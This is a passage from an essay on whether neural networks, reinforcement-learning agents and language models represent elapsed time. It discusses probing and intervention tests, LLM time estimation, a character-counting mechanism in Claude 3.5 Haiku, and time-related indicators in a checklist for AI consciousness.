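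The same problem arises in brains. Bi and Zhou discuss monkeys that felt two vibrations and reported which had the higher frequency. The monkeys didn't need to know how long the delay between the vibrations lasted, but elapsed time accounted for more than 75 per cent of the variation in the neurons' activity during the delay. In Bi and Zhou's networks, signals of elapsed time were stronger when the delay always had the same length, perhaps because the network could then prepare for what came next.

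### Moving the signal

Researchers can test whether an agent uses a decoded signal by changing the signal and checking whether behaviour shifts by the predicted amount. Suppose the agent with the fading unit normally presses a button five steps after the cue. Two steps after the cue, an experimenter sets the unit to 0.41, its normal value after four steps. If the unit controls the timing, the agent should press at the third step, two steps early. If the agent still presses at the fifth, the probe has found information that the agent doesn't use.

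The size and direction of the shift matter, because a large enough disturbance will upset almost any network. Stine and Jazayeri point out that activity can vary in directions unrelated to an animal's timing, and that noise in those directions should not affect when the animal responds. An experimenter could therefore shift a network's activity by the same amount in an unrelated direction, and the press should still come at the fifth step.

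Lin and colleagues ran a cruder test by setting units to zero. In both the timing task and the memory task, removing time cells or steadily climbing units harmed performance about as much as removing randomly chosen units. When they removed units only from the activity that the output layers received, leaving the recurrent network undisturbed, they had to silence many more units to do the same damage. The units seem to have helped mostly by maintaining the normal pattern of activity across the whole network. Setting units to zero can show that a network depends on them, but not that it depends on them to measure time.

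The length of a language model's written reasoning can be adjusted by degrees. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) reports that pushing a model's activity along a direction associated with finishing shortened its reasoning, and pushing the opposite way lengthened it. Gentle pushes changed accuracy by only about 1 per cent, but strong ones could leave the model stuck in repetitive loops. The direction might track how far the reasoning has progressed, or it might only affect how soon the model finishes.

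Even a shift of exactly the predicted size would not refute a deflationary explanation. If somebody bleaches a fading label, the household will throw the stew out early by a predictable number of days, even though the label doesn't represent days. This kind of intervention identifies the timing process, but it takes other evidence to show that the rest of the system uses that process as a quantity.

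### Using the signal again

A new task can provide such evidence if the researchers don't retrain too much of the network. If they freeze its recurrent part and train a new output layer, that layer is itself a kind of probe. The agent with random connections shows how well such a layer can work even when nobody trained the underlying process to keep time.

A correct first attempt would be more convincing. Suppose an agent learns in a kitchen that soup takes 6 steps under a red light and 12 under a blue one. In a garden, it learns to water plants for 6 steps under a red light. Then the garden light turns blue for the first time. If the agent waters for 12 steps, it must be able to apply what it learned about the blue light in the kitchen to another task.

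The results closest to this question are mixed. Lin and colleagues found that agents trained to compare durations then learned the memory task easily. Whether agents trained on the memory task could then learn to compare durations depended heavily on their network's random initial connections. These agents had units that carried information about elapsed time, but this did not ensure that they could learn a task that needed it.

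In a harder version of the kitchen task, Pednekar and colleagues used a different oven signal for each cooking time and added new times one by one. The agent had to take the soup out at the right time. If it had learned a general way to time things, each new duration should have taken no more practice than the one before. This roughly held for three or four durations, but adding a fifth took extra practice. An agent that learned a separate speed for each signal could show the same pattern. Pednekar and colleagues leave the question of whether the networks reuse a single representation to future work.

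### Steps and seconds

Changing the length of a step would disrupt the kitchen agent's timing but would not show that the agent had ever represented seconds, and the same is true of the temporal-difference learner. How the agent recovers would be more informative.

Suppose an agent has learned to wait 4, 8 and 16 steps for three soups. Each step then becomes twice as long, so every soup takes half as many steps. The agent practises only with the middle soup, until it waits 4 steps. If it then waits 8 steps for the slowest soup on its first attempt, its three durations must share one adjustable scale. If it had a separate setting for each soup, it would need to practise with each one.

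A related test changes the intervals themselves. *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory* (2024) trained agents at one time scale and tested them on intervals two and four times as long. According to Pednekar and colleagues, a memory designed to treat different time scales alike improved both performance and learning efficiency. But an agent might pass such a test because it ignores absolute durations, just as people can recognise a tune at different speeds without knowing how long it lasts.

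Timing is harder for language models. They produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) distinguishes "token time" from clock time. A model processes nothing between messages. While writing, it could in theory calculate the elapsed time from the number of tokens, if it had information about its speed. A 500-token answer takes ten seconds at 50 tokens a second and five seconds on a computer twice as fast, though the model goes through the same steps.

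In practice, language models are bad at judging time. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models from four families how long they would need for each of 68 tasks. Their estimates were four to seven times too long, and they predicted minutes for tasks that they finished in seconds. When the task that sounded more complex was the faster of two, GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, picked the right order only 18 per cent of the time. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) reports that 18 models often failed to allow for the time between a user's messages, so they relied on old information or looked things up again needlessly. To address this, *ChronoState* (2026) explores feeding the elapsed time into a model as a number outside the visible text.

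A system can have temporal content without being sensitive to the durations in question. A language model can write "this will take five minutes", which is about a duration, and be badly wrong because the estimate has little to do with how long its work takes. This is the reverse of the hamster, which arrives on time but may have no states about time at all.

### Counting towards the end of a line

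A network that represents elapsed time as a quantity should be able to combine it with other quantities. Bi and Zhou trained some networks to respond at the right place and the right time. These networks kept time and place largely separate, so a decoder fitted to trials at one place could read elapsed time at other places with better than chance accuracy. That would make the signal easy to reuse. But the task didn't require the networks to combine time and place, since they could get each right independently.

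The best example of combination in a language model involves counting characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. If a line holds 80 characters and already has 74, there is room for a space and "tree" but not for a space and "forest". The model adds up the lengths of the tokens on the line, and other parts of the network use this count to estimate the distance to the edge, which helps determine whether the model starts a new line.

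Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by intervening in it. They also found sequences of characters that disrupt the count, which they compare to visual illusions. The count can therefore be wrong, and the model combines it with the position of the edge. It measures position in a line rather than time, but it gives a standard for judging agents that keep time. If an agent had a similar count of steps, and could subtract it from a deadline in one task and multiply it by a speed in another, it would be hard to deny that the count represented a duration.

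### What a label describes

Even when a quantity can be read from a unit with a probe, other quantities may fit the unit's activity too. Lin and colleagues divided some agents into two networks, one to choose actions and one to estimate value. In the memory task, the value network developed many units whose activity steadily rose or fell, and the action network developed almost none. A unit that tracked value might output 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in the three steps before a reward of 1. We could label it "time since cue", "time until reward" or "expected future reward", because all three fit every trial in training.

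Changing the reward would test whether the unit's activity represents time or expected future reward. If the reward shrinks to 0.9, the unit's activity in the last step should fall from 1 to 0.9. A probe for time would then place the agent one step further from the reward than it was, so "expected future reward" would be the better label.

However, as with the values of a temporal-difference learner, that label may describe only the unit's functional role. To say that the unit represents a future reward, we would need a theory of content that explains why having this role makes it a representation, or evidence that other parts of the agent use its activity as information about the future. "Time since cue" is ambiguous in the same way, because it could describe a state that represents elapsed time or just a process that begins at the cue.

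### Sensitivity and representation in a list of indicators

The ambiguity matters in practice when researchers assess AI systems by checklist. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely it is that a system is conscious. It uses 206 indicators, several of which concern time, and relies mostly on experts to judge how likely the system is to have each one.

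| Indicator | What the experts judge | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Trace Conditioning | Can the system link two stimuli with a gap between them? | Sensitivity |
| Time-Gated Learning | Can it restrict learning to certain time windows? | Sensitivity |
| Time-sensitive Node Computations | Does the timing of inputs affect its processing? | Sensitivity |
| Time-ordering | Does it represent the order of events? | Representation |
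| What-Where-When Memory | Can it recall what happened, where and when? | Representation |

A temporal-difference learner with eligibility traces could plausibly satisfy all three sensitivity indicators, although nothing in it has to represent time. Whether it satisfies Time-ordering depends on how an expert interprets the question of whether a system can "represent and process" the order of events, "showing clear differentiation between earlier and later occurrences". The learner treats earlier and later states differently. Experts who agree about how it works could still disagree about whether this is enough or whether the learner also needs an internal state that represents order. They could disagree about What-Where-When Memory in scrub jays for the same reason.

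Shiller and colleagues recognise that some indicators, such as whether a language model has preferences, depend on an expert's theoretical views. Time-ordering is another such indicator. Their model could also count the same evidence more than once, because it treats indicators as independent given the broader feature they belong to, while one fading trace could make several of them true. Grouping similar indicators limits this problem, and Shiller and colleagues say that later versions could allow for correlations.

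Their indicators for goals come closer to distinguishing the information a system contains from the information it uses. Goal Representation Detection requires only that a probe could reveal which goal a system is pursuing. Despite the indicator's name, meeting it shows only that the information is present. Goal Steering requires that researchers can reliably change what the system pursues by altering its internal activity. An indicator for time could go further and require that, when researchers shift a system's decoded time since an event by a given amount, its behaviour shifts to match in two unrelated tasks without retraining.
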